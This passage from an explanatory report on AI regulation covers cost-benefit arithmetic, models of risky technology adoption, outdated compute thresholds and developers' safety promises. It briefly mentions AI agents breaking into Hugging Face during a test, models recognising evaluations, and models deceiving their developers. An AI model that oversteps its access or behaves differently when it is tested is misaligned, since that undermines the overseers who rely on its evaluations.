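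Other business groups have produced large estimates of economic losses for single states. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 act would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion. The act never took effect, so the projection can't be tested against actual results.

State laws may still slow the spread of AI, and a credible estimate of their cost would start with the size of that effect. Once Colorado's new law takes effect, economists could compare AI use at similar businesses on either side of the state's border.

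## How can the value lost be weighed against the harm avoided?

A rule that costs billions of dollars can still be worthwhile if it makes a large enough disaster less likely. We can calculate how much less likely with simple arithmetic. Economists have also built more complex models of how fast a society should adopt a dangerous technology, and the results vary widely with the assumptions.

### The break-even test

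A rule pays for itself if

> (reduction in yearly probability of catastrophe × size of harm) + ordinary harms avoided > yearly cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a narrow rule costs eight developers $25 million a year each, or $200 million in total, and prevents no ordinary harms. If the catastrophe it targets would do $1 billion of damage, the rule has to cut the catastrophe's yearly probability by 20 percentage points to break even, say from 25% to 5%. If the damage would be $1 trillion, a cut of 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, is enough.

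SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over $1 billion in property damage. Hardly anyone would claim that publishing safety reports could cut the yearly probability of such an event by 20 percentage points, so the case for a narrow law depends on disasters far larger than that minimum.

Suppose the rule also delays each year's new models by a week. If those models are worth $500 billion a year more to the economy than the ones they replace, a week's delay costs about $9.6 billion, or 48 times as much as the paperwork. The table shows how much the rule would then have to reduce the yearly probability of the harm to justify its cost.

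| Size of harm | Paperwork only ($200 million) | Paperwork and a week's delay ($9.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 points | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | 9.8 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | 0.98 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.002 points | 0.098 points |

If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and no rule can prevent more than that. Even a perfect rule would fail the test if it caused a week's delay. Legislators should therefore worry more about how long a rule delays a model than about how many documents it requires. SB 53 need not cause any delay, because it requires no approval before release, but a licence or a compulsory outside test could.

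A broad rule can pass the test without preventing any catastrophe. For example, a rule on automated hiring and lending might cost 50,000 firms $20,000 a year each, or $1 billion in total. If it prevents 80,000 unfair rejections a year, and each would have cost the applicant $15,000, it avoids $1.2 billion of harm and passes. But if it also drives some hiring tools off the market that had been saving employers $250 million a year, the total cost rises to $1.25 billion and the rule fails.

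Researchers could check most of these numbers a few years after the rule took effect by counting rejections and surveying firms. Some benefits would still be hard to value in dollars, as California's privacy agency found with reductions in discrimination.

### Putting a price on extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American government agencies commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

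His main scenario has a 1% risk of human extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year, even if nobody cares about future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations with other values, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

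Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. Neither result shows that a particular regulation is worthwhile. Jones assumes that spending reduces risk, whereas a disclosure law might not change what a company does.

The break-even test also works poorly for a harm this large. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a rule that cost $9.8 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by three in a million. Nobody could tell whether a rule had achieved that or had no effect, so almost any rule with a plausible argument for it would pass.

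### The value of AI itself

The benefits that a rule puts at risk could also be enormous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Using the AI for another year brings 10% more consumption at a 1% risk, which is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. People value their lives more highly as they grow richer, so at some point they should stop using the AI.

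That point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If satisfaction levels off quickly, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from ten years' consumption to five, and they should never start because life is already worth more than that. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

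In a second version of the model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At a risk aversion of about 1, each doubling of income adds almost the same satisfaction. At 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of all the satisfaction money can bring.

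| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Medical progress makes so much difference because it saves lives, and extinction would also be a loss of lives. This is the best argument for counting delay as a serious harm. Halving a death rate of 1% would save about 1.7 million Americans a year, or 33,000 a week. At $10 million per life, a week's savings would be worth far more than $9.6 billion. But a new drug also has to go through clinical trials, so releasing a model a week late might delay cures by much less than a week.

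Jones compares using AI with never using it, but most proposed rules would only slow AI down or add checks. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied the case for going slowly. Their model makes several assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.
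- The new technology may turn out to be very harmful. In their main example, the chance is 20%.
- If it is harmful, people find out at an unpredictable time, after 20 years on average, however many sectors are using it.
- The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.
- If disaster strikes, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

Every year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. On these numbers, the probability that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40. Waiting gives up some output, but a sector that switches too early may suffer the damage permanently. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others as confidence grows. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

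If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster progress favors slower adoption, because it increases the damage and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. A single tax would slow every sector but could not change the order in which they adopt, which may be wrong. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. The government could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leave the rest alone. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that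 some version of this policy is always better than no regulation when companies bear less than the full damage.

They think their results support the EU's approach of regulating "high-risk" uses more heavily. But the proof does not show that the EU has picked the right uses, and a regulator would need to know roughly how much damage each sector could do. The model also includes only firms that adopt AI, not those that develop it, so it has little bearing on laws like SB 53.

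The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that people will learn about the danger however little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls such learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms appear only when the technology is used.

Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefits a year but, if it is harmful, also does $4 billion of damage a year. For a single year, it is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. Now suppose a year of full use shows whether it is harmful, and people can then stop using it. They would continue for a second year only if it proved harmless, so it is worth trying as long as the chance that it is harmful is below 40%.

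The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms appear only in use** | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may try it on a small scale |
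| **Harms appear in the laboratory** | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

Both arguments can be right about different harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. A developer can, however, test before release whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and an epidemic cannot be undone. The case for caution is therefore stronger for the dangers that narrow laws address than for many ordinary uses of AI. But testing before release can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

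Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, and revise the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed minimum when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately. A company that stays below the cap may have seen bad news, or may be keeping the option to stop, and society benefits either way. But a regulator would still need to estimate the benefits and harms to set the cap.

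### Who captures the value of AI

A common argument for regulating developers instead of users is that users receive most of AI's value. Suppose a lawyer pays $200 a month for an AI tool that is worth $1,000 a month to her. The developer receives $200 and she gains the other $800. A rule that reduces the developer's profit affects only the $200, while a rule that stops her from using the tool destroys all $1,000. If most users are like her, a government can be fairly strict with developers without doing much economic damage.

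The premise is plausible because developers compete on price and some give their models away, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how the value is divided. The conclusion also depends on developers not passing the burden on.

Developers will probably absorb the cost of most paperwork, because a fixed cost gives them little reason to raise prices. Safeguards that run with every query, such as Anthropic's classifiers, add to the cost of each one, and customers may end up paying much of that.

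When a release is delayed, customers lose value that developers cannot absorb for them. A month's delay cost Larkspur, the fictional developer, $40 million in sales. If its customers benefit as much as the lawyer does, they lost another $160 million. Some could have switched to a rival's new model, unless the same rule was delaying every frontier developer. The larger the users' share of the benefit, the more a delay costs beyond what appears in developers' accounts. Anyone who cites that share to argue that regulating developers costs little has particular reason to be wary of rules that delay releases.

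*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates what customers might lose under a much stricter rule that applies only to developers. The regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI at about 1% and allows progress to fall at most a year behind schedule. To comply, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development and uses any spare capacity for more safety work. Customers lose all the value of the service for two years and 13% of it over five years. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

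Those figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. If the figures were right, the harm avoided would easily justify the value lost. How much value customers lose also depends on how productive safety research is. In a more favourable case, they would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

### The missing numbers

Paperwork costs are the easiest to estimate but matter least. In the narrow example, doubling them would mean the rule had to cut the probability of a $1 trillion harm by 0.04 percentage points, rather than 0.02, to break even. Adding a week's delay would raise the required cut to 0.98 points. Nobody has a good estimate of how long most proposed rules would delay a model or what the lost time would be worth.

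The reduction in probability is much harder to estimate. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. It is also unknown how much safety work a disclosure law causes that companies would not have done anyway. A decade without a catastrophe would not show that the law works, because catastrophes are rare and most people would expect such a decade with or without the law.

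Some economists conclude that the usual method fails here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Martin Weitzman and others to support strong precaution when the odds of catastrophe are deeply uncertain. This strengthens the case for acting, but a government still has to judge which measures would reduce the danger.

The test can at least show what each side has to believe. If the $200 million rule causes no delay, an opponent who accepts that a $1 trillion catastrophe is possible has to believe that the rule would cut its yearly probability by less than one in 5,000. If the rule causes a week's delay, a supporter has to believe that it would cut that probability by about one in 100, and therefore that the probability is at least that high without the rule.

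A rule could also make a catastrophe more likely. If it shifted dangerous work to less careful developers and raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, the added expected loss would equal the cost of all the paperwork.

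## How do rules backfire when a technology changes quickly?

A rule backfires when it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. Amodei believes that regulations commonly do this, especially when a technology is changing fast. Such a rule is usually harder to put right than one that merely costs too much or achieves nothing, because the damage can continue after the rule is repealed.

### Weak encryption that outlived the law

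In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but needed a licence to export it, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications. Officials readily approved exports only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits and the public keys used to exchange them were no longer than 512 bits.

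A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which soon became too few to keep a message secure. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to one encrypted message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Determined foreigners could also get strong encryption despite the controls, which covered software but not printed books. Supporters of the email program PGP printed its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them.

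Netscape, which made the leading web browser, wanted to sell its products abroad, so it built weak "export" modes alongside the strong ones in SSL, its system for encrypting web traffic. A browser and a website began each connection by agreeing on a mode both supported.

The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but the export modes stayed in the software. Removing them brought website operators no visible benefit and might have cut off visitors with old browsers. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key by renting about $100 worth of computing from Amazon. In March of that year researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

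1. A browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker on the same network, perhaps in a café, changes the request to one for an export mode.
3. The website still supports that mode and replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can read or alter the traffic, including passwords.

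More than a quarter of websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's. In May, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without the bug were at risk. After a week of preparatory computation, an attacker could break a typical vulnerable connection in about a minute.

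The policy was meant to protect American security, but it backfired by leaving Americans exposed 15 years after its repeal, even though they had always been free to use strong encryption. There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack before the disclosures, and the limits may have helped intelligence agencies for years, so the net effect is unknown.

The remedy would have been to plan for removing the export modes, for example by requiring government websites to switch them off once the limits ended. The danger is greatest for rules that change a product's design. A compulsory shutdown mechanism like the one in SB 1047 would remain in the software, where attackers might learn to trigger it, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework adds nothing to the software.

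Amodei's example of a simple rule that works is the export control on advanced chips, which is easier to enforce because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. AI model weights are much more like encryption software, because anyone with a copy can make another.

### Why training compute became a weaker proxy

Legal definitions also become outdated. EU legislators wrote the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose and had to add general-purpose models late in the process. Frazier warns that many American bills still treat AI as a static, uniform technology. Narrow laws mostly avoid this problem by defining the models they cover by the number of operations used in training, but that threshold has become outdated too.

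Training compute was a good guide to capability while developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. Models can now also gain ability from computation during use, for example by reasoning at length, as o1-mini does, or by attempting a problem a hundred times and choosing the best attempt. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with computation during use.

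Teaching models to reason has also lowered the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods developed around September 2024 cut the pre-training needed roughly tenfold. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from huge collections of data.) In Epoch's example, a developer can now spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on further training to get the performance that used to take $200 million and $2 million.

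GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it was better at many tasks, including coding. CSIS's list of three models above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. If the list is right, the threshold misses the stronger model. But the estimates are uncertain, and another list from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold.

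Bruegel notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached the top five in a popular ranking by users. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The other development is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7% after nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only about 29 times as many parameters, so the compute ratio probably leaves out the teacher and most of the student's own earlier training. Even so, a company that starts with a free model and a good teacher can add a great deal of ability with very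 little compute.

Both developments have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per answer, though it says developers are quickly learning to use more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best results developers get from a model after further training still rise smoothly with its pre-training compute before levelling off. Training compute therefore remains a useful first filter, but a model below the threshold may still be capable.

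The change has also made thresholds harder for outsiders to check. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on computation during use. Epoch found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but might be above it.

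### Repairing an ageing threshold

Europe can update its threshold but has been slow to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher one to relieve their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would needlessly regulate fewer ordinary models, but it would also miss more small, capable ones.

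Regulators can deal better with models below a compute threshold if they have the power to designate individual models. ESM3, an AI model for biology, took 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it. California's officials have no such power under SB 53.

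Other proposals would count computation during use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But users partly decide how much computation a model spends on an answer, so a developer couldn't calculate the total before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a simpler fix, which is to keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose further training lets them benefit from heavy computation during use.

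Regulators could also watch how people use models. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But it finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state. Monitoring individual queries also threatens users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

An outdated threshold can wastefully cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. It would backfire if it pushed developers towards methods that were harder to supervise. There is little evidence of this so far. Epoch attributes OpenAI's choices on GPT-5 to competition and the difficulty of scaling up the new methods, and doesn't mention regulation.

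### Activity that moves out of reach

Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. In France, firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with 49. Staying small for this reason is mostly wasteful, since these firms would often have been more productive if they had grown.

A similar response produced a true backfire under the US Endangered Species Act. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a landowner with woodpeckers may lose the right to cut the trees. This gave landowners a reason to destroy the habitat before the birds arrived. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) found that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees early if there were woodpecker colonies nearby. One widely used remedy is an agreement that limits a landowner's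 future obligations in return for looking after the habitat.

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for its own staff. It then uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on the large model's answers, and sells the smaller one. Because SB 53's definition does not mention artificial data, Larkspur could argue that the operations used to train the large model don't count towards the smaller model's total, and that it has not released a frontier model. Larkspur would still have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from its internal model, but its customers would get no report on the model they use. If the threshold led companies to keep their most capable models hidden for longer, it would reduce the openness that legislators wanted.

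Legislators could close this gap by counting the teacher model's compute, or by regulating the company instead of the model. Rules for internal use would help too. According to *Beyond Training*, the EU act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but the resulting duties are still undeveloped.

Moving abroad is a less useful way for developers to escape the rules, because both the EU act and the state laws can reach foreign developers that offer models to local users. But duties on a few large companies cannot stop capabilities from spreading through free models that run on a personal computer, which Epoch AI expects to make any new frontier capability widely available and unrestricted in under a year.

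### Tests that absorb effort

Amodei warns that overly prescriptive laws could require tests that waste time without improving safety, which he calls "safety theater". European car testing shows how a reasonable test can lose its value in this way. For decades, regulators measured fuel use and emissions in a laboratory using a fixed, public driving cycle, and carmakers learned to design cars for that cycle. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real fuel use exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Volkswagen went further and programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise when they were being tested. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

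Much of the effort to pass the test was wasted. The testing backfired when governments trusted the results and encouraged people to buy diesel cars that polluted more than petrol ones. Since 2017 the EU has also required tests on the road.

AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A compulsory test with a fixed method could therefore become misleading even if the developer is honest. The remedies are to let evaluators change their tests without new legislation and to monitor models after release.

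Some lines in Anthropic's own voluntary policy later looked silly to Amodei. They are also evidence of waste, since he doesn't claim that any of them increased the danger. He blames the pace of the technology, which makes it easy to "set rules about the wrong things".

Legislators in Utah and Washington want companion chatbots to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using a chatbot. Frazier thinks these reminders, which are meant to protect users, may lead people to ignore important notifications too. It is unclear whether this would happen.

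### Burdens that protect large companies

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. Within a week, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for their European visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

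Less competition was a side effect of a law about privacy, but for AI it could make a rule backfire. Frazier observes that rules favouring established companies might worsen the concentration of power, which is one of the main risks Amodei wants to reduce. The disclosure laws cost too little to reduce competition much among companies that can afford a frontier training run, but a slow and expensive licence could.

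### Duties that discourage looking for danger

A company that must report every danger it finds has a reason to look less carefully. If it does, the rule backfires, because the public ends up knowing less than before. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with compulsory reporting systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines.

Aviation found a good remedy. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. When the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report such incidents, many feared it would punish them.

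In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names from them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system has since received more than two million reports.

SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, but a developer that monitors its models less will find fewer cases to report. Existing pressure inside companies to find no danger could make this worse. Legislators could require monitoring as well as reporting, and reduce penalties for developers that report promptly. Bommasani and colleagues suggest exempting developers from some reporting duties if they test enough before release and publish a summary. No public evidence yet shows whether SB 53 has made developers monitor their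 models more or less carefully.

### How scope changes the danger

| | Narrow rule on frontier models | Broad rule on many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ageing definitions** | The number dates quickly, but legislators can replace it easily | Legislators have to keep long lists of uses and products current |
| **Moving out of reach** | Easier, because a developer can stay below one number | Harder, because most alternatives are also covered |
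| **Empty tests** | Regulators can fit the tests to a handful of companies | Thousands of very different firms may get the same checklist |
| **Protecting large companies** | Unlikely while the duties are cheap and fall on the richest firms | More likely, because small firms also pay the fixed costs |
| **Discouraging the search for danger** | One finding can bring regulators to a company's door | A firm that checks its hiring software for bias may create evidence against itself |

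### The dispute over drug approval

The 1962 amendments to US drug law are the standard example of a safety rule whose harms may have outweighed its benefits. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to prove that it worked, and no longer let a drug go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration raised no objection in time.

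The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known evaluation of the law in 1973. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used data on the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to it. He also found little sign that the law had reduced wasted spending on ineffective drugs. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

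Critics doubted that the law explained so much. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was evidently making new drugs harder to find, though the law probably made the decline about twice as steep. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2010) adds that American officials were considering whether drugs worked even before 1962, so the year is not a clean dividing line.

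Peltzman's view of the benefits has held up less well. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed more than 3,000 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors and patients had not driven these drugs off the market on their own.

The law almost certainly delayed some useful drugs. It backfired only if those delays harmed more patients than the ineffective or dangerous drugs would have, and neither the law's critics nor its defenders can count both groups. Part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers, and approval times fell sharply after Congress let the agency charge companies fees in 1992 to hire more. An AI law that required approval before release would run a similar risk.

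### Rules that pushed technology forward

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years. The companies objected that they didn't have the technology. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year, but it set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 model-year cars had catalytic converters. Congress later relaxed or delayed some of the final limits, and carmakers met most of them by 1981. The agency says new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

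The law required a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, so it did not tie them to the technology of 1970. This worked because inspectors could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. Nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model nearly as precisely.

Commercial aviation has also become much safer under detailed regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulation was not the only cause, since better engines, navigation and training all contributed, but strict rules did not prevent progress.

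### How common is backfire?

Nobody appears to have counted how often technology rules backfire. Clifford Winston (2006), an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed research on American economic policy and concluded that government failure may cost more than the market failures that policy is supposed to correct. His review supports the claim that rules often do badly, but much of the loss he describes comes from waste rather than from rules backfiring.

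In 2005 the White House budget office compared forecasts for 47 federal rules with later findings. The forecasts had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, underestimated it for 14 and been roughly accurate for 11. A rule can fall short of its forecast and still reduce the problem, however, and the sample included only rules that someone had later studied.

Criminologists have come closer to counting how often interventions backfire, though they studied programmes rather than regulations. Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque (2014) examined systematic reviews covering 574 tests of crime-prevention programmes and found 22 harmful effects, or about 4%. Backfire was uncommon but well worth checking for.

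Later evidence has also weakened some famous claims of backfire. In 1975 Peltzman argued that safer cars had led people to drive more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that greater use of belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

Amodei is right that rules often disappoint, but the evidence does not show that they commonly worsen the problems they are meant to solve. The risk may be higher when a technology changes quickly, but so far the support for that is mainly individual cases, such as the encryption limits, which people remember because they went wrong.

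## What have developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. They have kept many of the promises that were easy to keep. When a promise might have delayed a model, several companies interpreted it in a way that let them go ahead, or withdrew it. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped valuable work that no law had clearly required them to stop.

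### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share what they learned. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, reward people who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, and study risks to society.

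The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody was assigned to monitor them, and some were too vague to break, such as the one in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that was slightly worse than a rival's.

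The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because the companies promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that already had a framework and another 13 that had promised to write one. Twelve companies eventually published one and six signatories did not, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two of those six, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

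xAI met the deadline only in form. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version six months later.

### If-then rules in practice

The if-then rules in a safety framework matter most, because in them a company states in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A complete rule names a dangerous capability, the safeguards it requires, and what the developer will do if it can't provide them. For example, if tests show that a model gives beginners substantial help towards a biological weapon, the rule might require a filter that blocks nearly all such requests, and security good enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights. If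 the developer can't provide these safeguards, it pauses development or release until it can. Stelling and colleagues would also have the company state the maximum risk it will accept, so that outsiders can judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

Real frameworks are looser in every part. All twelve scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. Most companies say they "may consider" pausing or will act "as appropriate". OpenAI's leaders can decide to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, had authority over the final decision.

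Several companies also measure danger by comparison with their rivals. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked comparable ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. This is partly reasonable, because one company's caution achieves little if a rival sells the same capability. But if every company uses the others as its standard, they can all become less careful without breaking a promise.

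Companies can also rewrite their rules. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. The third version mentions only substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show outsiders unredacted documents. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They add that a company may simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

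### Evaluators and the White House Accord

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and while only staff are using it, whereas ordinary outside testers often arrive too late for that. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

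The pledge's value will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish. Stelling and colleagues read twelve frameworks, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

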